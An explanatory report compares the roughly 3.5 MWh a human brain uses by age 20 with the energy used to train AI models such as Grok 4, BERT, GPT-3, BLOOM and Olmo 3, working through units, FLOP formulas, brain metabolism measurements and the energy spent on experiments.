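# The energy a human uses to learn compared with the energy used to train frontier AI models

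## What is being compared and in what units

A person learns to speak, read and reason over the first two decades of life with a brain that runs on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a small light bulb. Developers of large AI models use far more energy to produce a single model. Producing Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). People often compare the two to suggest that machines learn wastefully, or that they could learn with much less energy. In February 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argued that the usual comparison is unfair.

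Sam Altman was speaking in New Delhi on 20 February at an event run by the Indian Express newspaper, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman's AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak*. TechCentral.ie presents his remark as a reply to Bill Gates, who had suggested that the efficiency of the human brain shows how much more efficient AI could become. Tom's Hardware's *AI energy efficiency comparisons 'unfair' bleats Sam Altman* (2026) quotes his complaint that people compare the energy used to train a whole model with what a human uses for "one inference query", meaning answering one question.

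Altman is right about this. Learning uses a large amount of energy once, while answering uses a small amount each time, so a fair comparison sets learning against learning or answering against answering. He then made three claims about how to do this, which are easier to judge separately.

Sam Altman has argued that humans need training too, and that it takes "like, 20 years of life" and all the food a person eats in that time (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage*). This compares human learning with AI training. But food supplies more energy than the brain uses, because it also powers the muscles, heart and gut, and whether to count that extra energy is debatable.

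Altman also wanted to count evolution, by including the 100 billion people who have ever lived, who learned to escape predators and to "figure out science or whatever". Children inherit the results of evolution through the genome, but they learn science through teaching, and AI models learn it too, through the text in their training data. Tom's Hardware objects that AI's total should then include the same energy, since humans designed the computers. If both totals include it, and it is as enormous as Altman implies, the ratio between them will be close to one, however much energy humans or AI used for learning.

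Altman's remaining claim leaves out training on both sides. He compares the energy ChatGPT uses to answer a question once it has been trained with the energy a person uses to answer the same question, and says AI has "probably" caught up already. Some of the coverage confused this with his point about evolution. Tom's Hardware took him to mean that AI catches up once the energy used by our ancestors is included. The longer quotation in The Mainstream's *Sam Altman defends AI energy use, compares ChatGPT efficiency to humans* rules out that reading, because his words about catching up come straight after the question about energy per answer. His other two points, about food and ancestors, are irrelevant to anyone who accepts this comparison as the only fair test.

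### Power and energy

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from units. Power is the rate of energy use, measured in watts (W). Energy is power multiplied by time. A 20-watt bulb that burns for 50 hours uses 1,000 watt-hours, or one kilowatt-hour (kWh), the unit on a household electricity bill. A thousand kilowatt-hours make a megawatt-hour (MWh), and a thousand megawatt-hours make a gigawatt-hour (GWh). Engineers also use the joule, which is one watt for one second, so a watt-hour is 3,600 joules.

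Throughout this report, the reference human is a brain that draws 20 W from birth to age 20. Twenty years is about 175,000 hours, so the brain uses about 3.5 MWh.

Popular accounts tend to quote the brain's power and leave out the time. Riaz's *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power* compares the brain's 20 watts with the "vast computing infrastructure and energy" that AI can require. This is harmless as a way to convey that brains are frugal, but it fails as arithmetic because watts and watt-hours measure different things, as speed and distance do. Dividing the 310 GWh used to train Grok 4 by the brain's 20 W gives about 1.8 million years, which is how long one brain could run on that electricity, not how many times more efficient one learner is than the other.

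Comparing watts with watts is legitimate, but it measures the rate of energy use rather than the total. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the computers training OpenAI's GPT-4 drew about 19 megawatts and those training xAI's Grok 3 about 110 megawatts. The second figure equals the power of 5.5 million human brains. But a training run lasts months, while a human upbringing lasts 20 years. A run that drew 110 megawatts for 100 days (an illustrative duration, not Grok 3's actual one) would use 264 GWh, about 75,000 times the reference human's 3.5 MWh. The energy ratio is smaller than the power ratio because the human spends 73 times as long learning.

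The same conversion helps test Altman's claim about answers. In a June 2025 blog post, which Quiroz-Gutierrez cites, he put an average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours. A brain at 20 W uses that much in about a minute. Ostrovsky gives 0.6 watt-hours for a 100-word message to a free chatbot, or nearly two minutes of brain time, but that figure includes a share of the energy used to develop the model, which Altman's test leaves out. Altman's figure predates GPT-5 and later models, and AI agents, which work through long tasks, use substantially more energy than chatbots. The result therefore depends on what someone asks, how long a person would take to answer, and whether the two answers are equally good.

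### Training, inference and the counting of operations

A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. People loosely compare a parameter to the strength of a synapse, the junction between two neurons. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The web-page dataset in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) contained 16.2 billion words, which became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word.

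Training sets the model's parameters. The computer runs a stretch of text through the model, which assigns a probability to each possible next token. The computer then compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows, calculates which way a small change to each parameter would have improved the prediction, and makes those changes. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. Developers now add further stages, such as practice on problems with a reward for right answers, which also change the parameters. Inference comes after training, when the model produces answers for users and its parameters stay fixed.

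The unit for all this work is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Recent frontier models, the most capable of their time, take around 10²⁶ of them to train. If everyone on Earth did one such sum every second, Ostrovsky notes, they would need about 400 million years. (FLOP is an amount of work. Chip makers advertise FLOP per second, a rate, and the two are as easy to mix up as watt-hours and watts.)

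Nobody has to count the operations one by one, because a simple rule gives the total to a good approximation:

**training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens**

The 6 is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Running a token forward through the model takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes 2. Working out the corrections, called the "backward pass", takes about twice as many operations, which adds 4. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, explains that the backward pass needs two sets of derivatives, one for the parameters and one for the model's intermediate results, and that each takes about as much computation as the forward pass.

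Kaplan and colleagues knew that their rule was a simplification. It leaves out the computation that relates each token to the text before it, which is small when the text is short compared with the width of the model and grows as the text lengthens. For models that use only some of their parameters to process each token, only those active parameters count. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the rule for training on text, and *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) applies it to reinforcement learning.

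DeepMind's 2022 model Chinchilla, for example, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, had four times as many parameters but took nearly the same computation to train, 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, because it was trained on far fewer tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes models of Gopher's type as undertrained, meaning they were too large for the amount of text they saw. The same computation would have produced better results with a smaller model and more text. Two learners can therefore do equal amounts of computation and learn different amounts, which matters a good deal for the comparison with humans.

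Inference needs only the forward pass, so it takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token (*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, 2026). A model with 100 billion active parameters that processes 500 tokens performs 10¹⁴ operations, roughly Ostrovsky's figure for a typical chatbot response. On these figures, a frontier training run takes as much computation as a trillion such responses. Altman complained that people compare training a model with one human answer, and that comparison is therefore off by a very large factor.

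### From operations to energy

The other formula turns a count of operations into energy:

**energy = FLOP ÷ (FLOP per joule)**

The divisor is the number of operations the equipment performs per joule. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Epoch AI, 2024) lists a peak of 1.4 trillion operations per second per watt for Nvidia's H100, a chip used to train many recent models. A watt is a joule per second, so this equals 1.4 trillion operations per joule.

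Real training runs perform fewer operations per joule than the chip's peak. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, the largest training run it knows of, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The 310 GWh it used equal 1.1 × 10¹⁵ joules, which works out to about 450 billion operations per joule, a third of the peak. Chips seldom run at full speed, and networking and cooling also use electricity. Both the FLOP and energy figures are Epoch AI's outside estimates, so the result is only a rough guide to how such a data centre performs.

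The two formulas together show that a learner can use more energy because it performs more operations or because each operation uses more energy. If one learner uses 90,000 times the energy of another, it might be performing 90,000 times as many operations at the same energy per operation, the same number at 90,000 times the energy per operation, or 300 times as many at 300 times the energy per operation. The total energy alone is not enough to determine which.

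The difference matters for Gates's argument. Riaz describes two reasons why the brain's hardware uses little energy: neurons spend energy only where there is a signal to send, and memory sits in the same synapses that do the processing, whereas an ordinary chip keeps moving data between separate memory and processor. Both features concern the energy used per operation, whether or not engineers can copy them. If they account for most of the gap, the brain's example is mainly useful to chip designers. But if the brain gets by with far fewer operations, better training methods could in principle save a great deal of energy on existing chips.

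Neurons do not perform floating-point operations, so any figure for the number of operations a brain performs is an estimate of equivalent work, and such estimates are contested. We can say with some confidence how much machine computation the brain's energy could power. At Grok 4's 450 billion operations per joule, 3.5 MWh is enough for about 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP. In Epoch AI's list, that falls between the training compute of Grover-Mega and RoBERTa Large, two language models from 2019 that could not do what an educated 20-year-old can.

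### The headline ratio and the choices behind it

The reference human uses 3.5 MWh. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 used about 310 GWh, based largely on xAI's often vague public statements. The ratio is therefore roughly 90,000 to one, but some of the choices behind it could change it by orders of magnitude.

The human figure of 3.5 MWh covers only the brain. A broader count could include the energy used by the rest of the body, by growing and cooking food, and by the parents and schools a child learns from. It could also include the energy used by evolution, as Altman does, or try to count only the part that accounts for the structure evolution left in the newborn brain. Each addition raises the human figure and shrinks the ratio of AI to human energy, unless some of the same energy should also be counted for the AI.

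The machine's figure covers only the final training run that produced the model xAI released. Companies also run experiments and train models they never release. Ostrovsky reports that for OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs made up less than a quarter of research and development computing. Counting the other work would widen the gap. Dividing the training energy among everyone who uses the model would narrow the gap and might reverse it, because a model can serve many millions of people and a brain serves one.

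The two learners may also not have learned the same thing. Grok 4 was trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime and can answer questions in more fields than any one person, while a 20-year-old can do many things that were never in Grok 4's training. A narrower comparison, on a single skill or an equal quantity of text, may give a very different ratio.

The ratio also depends on which model is chosen, because the energy used to train frontier models keeps growing. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. More efficient chips offset some of that growth, but Epoch AI finds that the power drawn by these runs has still slightly more than doubled each year, and the runs have also become longer. A ratio based on Grok 4 describes the frontier of mid-2025, and one based on GPT-3,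 from 2020, would be much smaller.

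## The energy a human brain uses by age 20

The figure of 20 W comes from measuring how much oxygen or glucose the brain takes up per minute. The brain runs almost entirely on glucose, a sugar, which it burns with oxygen from the blood. This reaction releases a known amount of energy for each gram of glucose or oxygen used, so the brain's power can be calculated from either rate.

### Measuring the brain's power

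In the 1950s, researchers measured blood flow through the brain by having people inhale nitrous oxide and tracking its uptake. They multiplied the blood flow by the difference in oxygen between the blood entering the brain and the blood leaving it, which gave the oxygen used. The physiologist Seymour Kety, quoted in the review *Where Is the Oxygen?*, put the average at 3.5 millilitres a minute for every 100 grams of brain. That is about 50 millilitres a minute for the whole brain, or a fifth of what the resting body uses. A more recent review, *Synapses*, gives 49 millilitres a minute for a 1.4 kg brain.

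Burning glucose releases about 21 kilojoules per litre of oxygen used. The brain uses 0.049 litres of oxygen a minute, so it releases about 1,030 joules a minute, or 17 W.

Glucose uptake gives a higher estimate. *Metabolic compartmentalization between astroglia and neurons in physiological and pathophysiological conditions* reports that 100 grams of adult brain take up 31 micromoles of glucose a minute, or 434 micromoles for a 1.4 kg brain. At 2.8 joules per micromole, that is 20 W. The paper's oxygen figure, 156 micromoles per 100 grams a minute, again gives 17 W. The glucose estimate is higher because the brain doesn't fully burn all the glucose it takes up. Complete combustion uses six molecules of oxygen for each molecule of glucose, but the paper's figures give a ratio of about five, and Kety's ratio was 5.54.

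Oxygen use is therefore the better measure of the energy the brain releases, and 17 W is probably more accurate than 20 W. *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, uses 17 W. But 20 W is the convention, and *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* (Chiel, Coggan and colleagues, 2026) still uses it to compare brains with supercomputers.

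Some publications give figures as low as 12 W, including *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, which argues that a superhuman AI would need an impossible amount of power. One likely source of the low figures is confusion between the whole brain and its outer layer, the cerebral cortex. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* estimates that the human cortex uses 62 grams of glucose a day, which is 12 W. Low figures can also come from the common shortcut of taking a fifth of the body's resting energy use, which gives 20 W for a body that uses 100 W, but only 12.6 W for a small adult who uses 1,300 kilocalories a day.

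### The yearly and lifetime sums

At 20 W, a brain uses 175 kWh a year. The reference human's brain uses 3.5 MWh by age 20, 5.3 MWh by 30 and 14 MWh by 80. If producing Grok 4 took as much energy as 4,000 Americans use in a year, one American uses as much energy in about two and a half weeks as the reference human's brain uses in 20 years.

At 17 W the total by age 20 would be 3.0 MWh, and at 12 W it would be 2.1 MWh. These totals don't account for sleep, because the usual measurements are of people who are awake. Markovic, Mizrahi and colleagues (2020) report in *Physics for Neuromorphic Computing* that sleep cuts the brain's consumption by 10 to 30%, so sleeping eight hours a night would lower the daily average by a further 3 to 10%.

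### Correcting for childhood

A newborn's brain is small and uses much less than 20 W, while a five-year-old's brain uses more energy than an adult's, so a constant 20 W is a poor estimate for a child. *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development* (Kuzawa, Chugani and colleagues, 2014) estimates how the brain's energy use changes from birth to adulthood.

The researchers combined two kinds of brain scan. Positron emission tomography (PET) measures how fast each gram of tissue uses glucose by following a radioactive tracer that brain cells absorb as they absorb glucose. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) measures the size of the brain. Multiplying the rate by the size gives the glucose use of the whole brain. Researchers cannot ethically inject healthy children with a radioactive tracer for research alone. The team instead used old PET scans of 29 children whose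 doctors had suspected a brain disorder but who turned out to be healthy, according to Science News' *A hungry brain slurps up a kid's energy*. The brain sizes came from other children.

Aronoff, Ragin and colleagues (2022) report in *Why do humans undergo an adiposity rebound?* that the brain's glucose use peaked at age 5.2, at 167 grams a day for boys and 146 for girls. At 15.6 kilojoules per gram, that is about 30 W and 26 W. The brain's share of the body's resting energy use peaks in childhood at about 66% in boys and 65% in girls, compared with 20 to 25% in adults. As a share of the body's total daily energy needs, including growth and movement, the peak is about 43%. The newborn's share of resting energy was lower, at 53% for boys and 60% for girls, although Kuzawa and colleagues had reason to expect the peak at birth, when the brain is largest relative to the body.

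Aronoff and colleagues, who include Kuzawa, checked the curve with a different method. They used MRI to measure blood flow to the brain in 82 people aged up to 60, then estimated glucose use from the flow. They found that glucose use peaked at age 5.6, at 143 grams a day, very close to the earlier figure for girls and somewhat below the one for boys.

The effect of the childhood peak on the 20-year total depends mostly on how far the brain's power use falls afterwards. If it rises steadily from 4 W at birth to 28 W at age five (midway between boys and girls), then falls steadily to 20 W at age 20, the brain averages 22 W and uses 3.9 MWh in total, a tenth more than the reference human's. But Aronoff and colleagues describe the childhood peak as twice the adult level, which would put adults at about 14 W on the same scale. If power use falls to that level by age 20, the total is 3.5 MWh, the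 same as the reference human's, because the extra energy used in middle childhood offsets the small size of the infant brain and the lower adult figure.

Other sources support a wider range of estimates. *Glucose metabolism impairment as a hallmark of progressive myoclonus epilepsies* describes the brain's glucose use as reaching twice the adult rate at age three or four and staying there until nine. It also cites oxygen use at age six that is only 25% above that of young adults. The table applies the same straight-line method to each pattern, starting from 4 W at birth except in the constant case.

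| Pattern assumed | Average power to age 20 | Energy by age 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 20 W (the reference human) | 20 W | 3.5 MWh |
| Peak of 28 W at 5, falling to 20 W | 22 W | 3.9 MWh |
| Peak of 28 W at 5, falling to 14 W | 20 W | 3.5 MWh |
| 40 W from 4 to 9, falling to 20 W | 31 W | 5.4 MWh |
| Oxygen-based: peak of 21 W at 6, falling to 17 W | 17 W | 3.0 MWh |

The 5.4 MWh is probably too high. It applies the doubling seen in glucose use to an adult figure that already overstates the energy released. A growing brain also turns some of its glucose into fats and proteins instead of burning it. How much glucose goes unburned in childhood is still disputed, and there are few measurements of healthy children to settle it. *Trajectories of Brain Lactate and Re-visited Oxygen-Glucose Index Calculations* argues that the proportion is no higher in children, and that the apparent mismatch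 between glucose and oxygen use comes largely from the factor researchers use to convert tracer uptake into glucose.

The comparison with AI changes little across the full range of human totals. The 310 GWh for Grok 4 is about 57,000 times the highest total, 5.4 MWh, and about 103,000 times the lowest, 3.0 MWh. The reference figure of 3.5 MWh falls between them.

### How much of the energy pays for learning

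Jamadar and colleagues estimate that a goal-directed task raises the brain's power use by only about 5%, or 1 W on top of 20 W. For a person who concentrated for eight hours every day for 20 years, the extra watt would add about 58 kWh, less than 2% of the energy the brain used in that time.

The 5% is the difference in energy use between a brain working on a task and a brain at rest, so it doesn't measure the energy used for learning. A resting brain uses much of its energy to keep cells alive and ready to fire, but it uses some to consolidate memories, a process that continues after the task has ended. The 5% also includes effort from which the person learns nothing, such as adding up a long column of figures.

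A more direct estimate starts with the energy needed to change synapses. Karbowski (2021), in *Energetics of stochastic BCM type synaptic plasticity and storing of accurate information*, cites his earlier model of the molecules involved, in which these changes use 4 to 11% as much energy as fast synaptic signalling. Keeping a memory for longer took relatively little extra energy. Jamadar and colleagues attribute 49% of the energy used by grey matter, the tissue that holds most of the synapses, to synaptic signalling. Together, these figures imply that changing synapses takes 2 to 5% of grey matter's energy. If that held for the whole brain, changing synapses would use 70 to 190 kWh by age 20.

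Karbowski calculated this energy from models rather than measuring it, and he calls his estimate minimal. It covers activating proteins and moving receptors in existing synapses. It leaves out the growth and removal of connections, which Chiel and colleagues count as a further use of energy.

Children also have far more synapses than they will eventually keep. According to Simon, in *Inside the very hungry brains of preschoolers*, Kuzawa attributes the peak at age five to these extra synapses, which he thinks children maintain to support their rapid learning. This fits the finding in *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) that the energy used per synapse stays nearly constant as a mammal's brain develops, which means a brain with more synapses needs more energy. If the brain's power use peaks at 28 W and falls to 20 W, the energy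 above the adult level adds up to about 0.6 MWh. Counting all of it as energy used for learning would overestimate that energy, since the extra synapses also carry ordinary signals.

Learning could account for anywhere from 2% to nearly 20% of the brain's energy use, depending on how learning is defined. The case for counting only this share is that a child's brain also controls breathing, recognizes faces, keeps the body upright and answers questions during those 20 years. A model's training energy excludes the energy it later uses to answer questions, so it seems inconsistent to include 20 years of such activity in the human total.

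No one can separate the energy the brain uses to learn from the energy it uses for everything else. Markovic and colleagues point out that the brain never stops learning, so its energy use can't be divided between learning and inference. In *More than MACs*, Olin-Ammentorp (2025) similarly argues for counting all of it. He accepts that the brain is also keeping itself alive and processing sights and sounds while it handles words. But he says these processes, without which the brain would learn nothing, are not "optional" and belong in the total.

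A stronger reason to count all of the brain's energy is that the totals for AI training also include more than the energy used to update the model. Synapses change in response to the firing of the neurons on either side of them, so the firing is part of learning, much as the forward pass is part of training a model. The forward pass accounts for about a third of the operations in training, and nobody subtracts it because it resembles inference. The machine's total also includes overheads such as cooling. Dividing the 310 GWh for Grok 4 by the 70 to 190 kWh for synaptic change would give a ratio of between 1.6 and 4.4 million, but it would compare the energy for one part of human learning with all the energy used to train the machine.

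For a comparison of total energy, then, 3.5 MWh is the fairer figure. It is best understood as an upper limit on what the brain spent on learning, with everything else it did in those 20 years thrown in. (Olin-Ammentorp goes further and counts the whole body at 100 W, a choice that raises separate questions.)

### An early comparison with BERT

In 2020, Markovic and colleagues published one of the earlier versions of this comparison to show why engineers should build neuromorphic hardware, meaning chips that imitate the brain. They compared the brain with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that was then among the best at processing text. They wrote that 1,000 kWh can run a brain for six years but can train BERT on 64 graphics chips for only 80 hours.

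The human side of the calculation is sound. A brain running at a constant 20 W would use 1,000 kWh in 5.7 years. A child's brain, on the pattern that peaks at 28 W, would take slightly more than six years, because its low power use in infancy offsets its high power use in the preschool years.

A child's brain uses about as much energy in six years as BERT's training did, but it does much more with that energy. The child learns to see, walk, talk and deal with other people, while BERT learned only to process text. BERT's 1,000 kWh is less than a third of what the reference human's brain uses by age 20, so in 2020 a leading language model could still have taken less energy to train than a young adult's brain had used. By Epoch AI's estimate, training Grok 4 took about 310,000 times as much energy as training BERT. The huge gap in total energy is therefore recent, and it opened because developers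 chose to train much larger models on much more data.

Markovic and colleagues also compared the brain and BERT one operation at a time. They estimated that a synaptic event uses 26 femtojoules and a change to one of BERT's parameters uses about 100 picojoules, nearly 4,000 times as much. They warned that a fair comparison at this level is difficult. The two figures describe different things, because a synaptic event passes on a signal and need not change the synapse. Their figure for BERT also counts every word as a separate change to every parameter, although training processes about 100,000 words before each change.

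The energy figure for BERT covers a single training run, done after the network's design was settled. Markovic and colleagues estimated that searching for a good design and good training settings could multiply the energy by up to 1,000. The single run used less than a third of the reference human's total, but at that upper limit BERT would have needed 1 GWh, nearly 300 times the human's total.

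## Olmo 3: a training run whose energy was measured

Markovic and colleagues had an energy figure for BERT's final run but had to guess how much energy the experiments before it used. Both figures are public for Olmo 3, a family of language models that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025. The family comes in two sizes, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Each size has an Instruct version, which answers directly, and a Think version, which writes out a long chain of reasoning first.

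*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the energy used at each stage of developing Olmo 3. By its figures, the final training of the 32B Think model used about 1,600 MWh, as much as 460 reference humans. The whole project, including experiments and failed runs, used about 12,300 MWh, as much as 3,500 reference humans.

### From chip power to data-centre energy

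Olmo 3 trained on Nvidia H100 GPUs, graphics processors that are also used for AI. The team recorded the chips' power more than once a second. Frequent readings matter because a chip's power use varies. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) had reported that H100s training one of the institute's earlier models averaged over 600 W each, but fell to little more than 100 W whenever the system saved a copy of the model. For that study, the researchers logged the power of one eight-chip server during each run and scaled the result up to the rest, as many as 128 servers.

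Two multipliers turn the chips' energy into an estimate for the whole data centre:

**data-centre energy = GPU energy × 1.74 × 1.2**

The factor of 1.74 accounts for the other equipment, such as ordinary processors, storage and networking. The factor of 1.2 accounts for cooling and electrical losses. It is the data centre's power usage effectiveness (PUE), its total energy divided by the energy that reaches the computing equipment. Pretraining the 32B model, for example, took 1.05 million GPU-hours at an average of about 649 W, or 681 MWh. Multiplying by 1.74 gives 1,186 MWh, and multiplying that by 1.2 gives 1,423 MWh.

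So the team measured slightly less than half of the total and estimated the rest. The 1.74 was not measured on the cluster that trained Olmo 3. Epoch AI derived it from Nvidia's specifications for a newer system, the GB200, running at full load. The PUE has a firmer basis. Morrison and colleagues report in the 2025 study that the data centre's operator gave them a range of 1.1 to 1.2, and that they used the upper end.

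A fixed multiplier also assumes that the other equipment uses less power whenever the chips do. Much of that equipment keeps running while the chips are idle, so the method probably underestimates the energy used in stages with a lot of idle time.

### Energy by stage

Pretraining on about 6 trillion tokens used 94% of the energy that went into the 32B model's base. The institute then trained this base further on selected data, long documents and worked examples of reasoning. The Think and Instruct models share all of this training, then diverge.

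| Stage | 7B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| Shared base | 315 MWh | 1,515 MWh |
| Further training for Think | 8.5 MWh | 98 MWh |
| Further training for Instruct | 4.6 MWh | 5.7 MWh |

Together these final runs used 1,947 MWh. Morrison and colleagues emphasize that the further training for the 32B Think model used 17 times as much energy as that for Instruct. But training their shared base used far more energy than either model's further training, so the finished Think model used only 6% more energy in total than the finished Instruct model.

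Nearly all of Think's extra energy went on reinforcement learning. In this stage the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes it more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that succeeded. One group of chips generates the answers, and another uses the results to adjust the model's parameters. The chips that generated answers used 86 of the 98 MWh.

Generating trial answers takes a lot of computing time because the model has to write them one token at a time, with each token depending on the ones before it. Pretraining uses text that already exists, so the chips can process many tokens of a document at once. Think's trial answers averaged over 10,000 tokens and could reach 32,768. The chips that adjusted the parameters spent about three-quarters of their time waiting for answers, and a few very long answers could delay the rest.

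Reinforcement learning for the 32B Think model used about 19 joules for each token that went into adjusting the parameters, 22 times the roughly 0.85 joules per token used in pretraining. It was still a small part of the total energy because it involved only 18.7 billion tokens, about 0.3% of the number used in pretraining. It raised the models' scores on tests of complex reasoning by five or six points over the previous stage.

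### What the 460 includes

Training the 32B Think model took 1,613 MWh, including the training of its base model, or 460 times the reference human's 3.5 MWh. The chips alone used about 770 MWh, or 220 times the human figure. The rest went on supplying, connecting and cooling the chips, which the heart, lungs and blood do for a brain. The human figure covers only the brain, so 220 is arguably the better ratio to use.

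The ratio is far below the 90,000 for Grok 4 mainly because Olmo 3 is a much smaller project. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, pretraining the 32B model took about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 1/400 of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Pretraining ran at about 225 billion operations per joule, half the rate that Epoch AI's estimates imply for Grok 4.

### The experiments behind the final runs

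The final runs took 1.49 million of the project's 8.34 million GPU-hours. The other 82% went to development: trial runs to choose settings, comparisons of different data, tests of individual changes, and failed runs. These figures don't include the time the institute spent generating artificial training data on Frontier, a US government supercomputer that uses a different make of chip.

Morrison and colleagues break down the project's total in carbon emissions, which convert to about 8.3 GWh for development, 2.0 GWh for generating data and 1.9 GWh for the final runs. The whole project therefore used about six times as much energy as the final runs, far below the factor of 1,000 that Markovic and colleagues gave as an upper limit for BERT. These totals exclude the energy used to manufacture the chips, which Morrison and colleagues don't estimate. They do estimate the water used and the carbon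 emitted in manufacturing, and put the carbon at about 4% of the project's emissions.

Development took 68.5% of the GPU-hours in pretraining, the smallest share of any stage, because a single full-size run is so large. The share was largest for choosing and mixing data. Experiments on data and in the training stage that followed pretraining took 2.4 million GPU-hours, nearly twice as many as the final pretraining of both models.

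The institute's earlier models needed much less experimentation. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* says development took about 50% of their total computing, but this misstates the 2025 study, in which development used 459 MWh and the final runs 913 MWh. Development used half as much energy as final training, or a third of the total. The share rose from a third to 81% with Olmo 3, a bigger increase than the newer paper reports. The paper attributes the increase to the added training stages, because each has its own settings and data to choose, and Olmo 3 had at least six stages that needed this work.

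Final runs seem to take a similar share of computing at commercial developers. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that they took 9.6% of what OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024. Using documents from the stock-market listings of two Chinese companies, it puts the share at 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax. If energy use were proportional to spending, all of these companies' research and development computing would have used about four to ten times as much energy as their final runs alone.

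Energy use probably isn't exactly proportional to spending. A rented chip costs the same whether busy or idle but draws less power when idle, and Denain and Wu note that chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs. The companies' totals also include basic research and models they never released, so attributing the full totals to the released models would be wrong.

### Whether failed experiments should count

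Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) argue in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* against attributing the energy used to search for a good design to a single model. They compare the search to designing an LED light bulb with simulations on a supercomputer. Nobody would add the energy of the simulations to every bulb, and the design may save far more energy than the simulations used.

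One example is the Evolved Transformer, a network design that Google found through an automated search. The search used 7.5 MWh, and using the design to train one later model, Meena, saved about 15 times the search's emissions. Outside researchers had earlier estimated the search's energy almost 19 times too high because they assumed that Google had tested every candidate at full size.

The argument works for Olmo 3 up to a point. The 12.3 GWh produced four finished models, so it is misleading to compare all of it with one human. Another developer could also use what the institute learned and skip many of the experiments. But the light bulb is a poor comparison because AI developers experiment again for every new generation of models. The experiments behind Olmo 3 used over four times as much energy as its final runs, even though the institute had already learned from several earlier models.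 A total for the energy it took to reach a given level of AI should include those experiments.

In the comparison with a human, a child's own mistakes are most like the wrong answers a model gives during reinforcement learning, rather than the developers' experiments. The 3.5 MWh already includes the child's mistakes, since they happen during the 20 years, and the final run includes the model's wrong answers. When an experimental run ends, developers usually discard its parameters and carry only a decision over to the released model, such as how large to make each adjustment or how much computer code to include in the data.

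Evolution is a closer match. Over many generations, people and their ancestors lived with slightly different brains, and the genome passed on the designs that worked but nothing those individuals had learned. The experiments with data look more like the work of generations of teachers, who found out what to teach children and in what order. The reference human's 3.5 MWh includes neither the energy of evolution nor that of those teachers, so the comparison should use only the final run, which gives a ratio of 460. Using the whole project's ratio of 3,500 would count the search for a good design on one side only.

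### Earlier figures and what they cover

The best-known figure for the energy used to train a language model is 1,287 MWh, for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Patterson and colleagues calculated it from measurements that OpenAI supplied. The training took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, which 10,000 Nvidia V100 chips would complete in 14.8 days at their measured speed. Each chip, with its share of the server's fans, memory and processors, drew 330 W, and the data centre's PUE was 1.10. Multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the power per chip and the PUE gives the published total. It covers only the final run and is about 370 times the figure for the reference human.

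Pretraining the 32B Olmo 3 model took nearly four times as many operations as training GPT-3 but only about a tenth more energy. Better chips account for much of the difference.

Over a thousand researchers built BLOOM in an open project that ended in 2022. It has about as many parameters as GPT-3, but the published figure for its training energy is much lower, at 433 MWh. Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023) calculated this figure in *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* by multiplying 1.08 million GPU-hours by 400 W, the chips' rated maximum power. The calculation leaves out the rest of the data centre. They also measured the cluster's power draw during training at 200 kW, of which 91 kW went on cooling, networking and keeping idle servers switched on. Adding 91 kW for the whole run brought their total to 690 MWh.

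The sum probably counts some energy twice, because a chip's rated maximum already includes the power it uses when idle. A simpler calculation from the same measurements, 200 kW for the 118 days of training, gives about 570 MWh, or 160 reference humans.

BLOOM's measurements also suggest that the overheads assumed for Olmo 3 may be too high. BLOOM's cluster as a whole drew about 1.3 times its chips' rated power, while the estimate for Olmo 3's pretraining is 1.9 times. The machines were different, so this is only a rough check. With overheads like BLOOM's, the 32B Think model would have used about 1,100 MWh, equivalent to 310 reference humans.

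The BLOOM project's experiments also used a lot of energy. The chips used 1,163 MWh across all the project's computing, and the final run accounted for 37% of that.

Meta's published method for estimating training energy became less complete between its first LLaMA model and Llama 3.1. *LLaMA* (2023) multiplied GPU-hours by the chips' power and by PUE. Meta's description of Llama 3.1 (2024), which appears on Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, gives GPU-hours and a power of 700 W. It describes the power as adjusted for "power usage efficiency", but 700 W is just the rated maximum of an H100.

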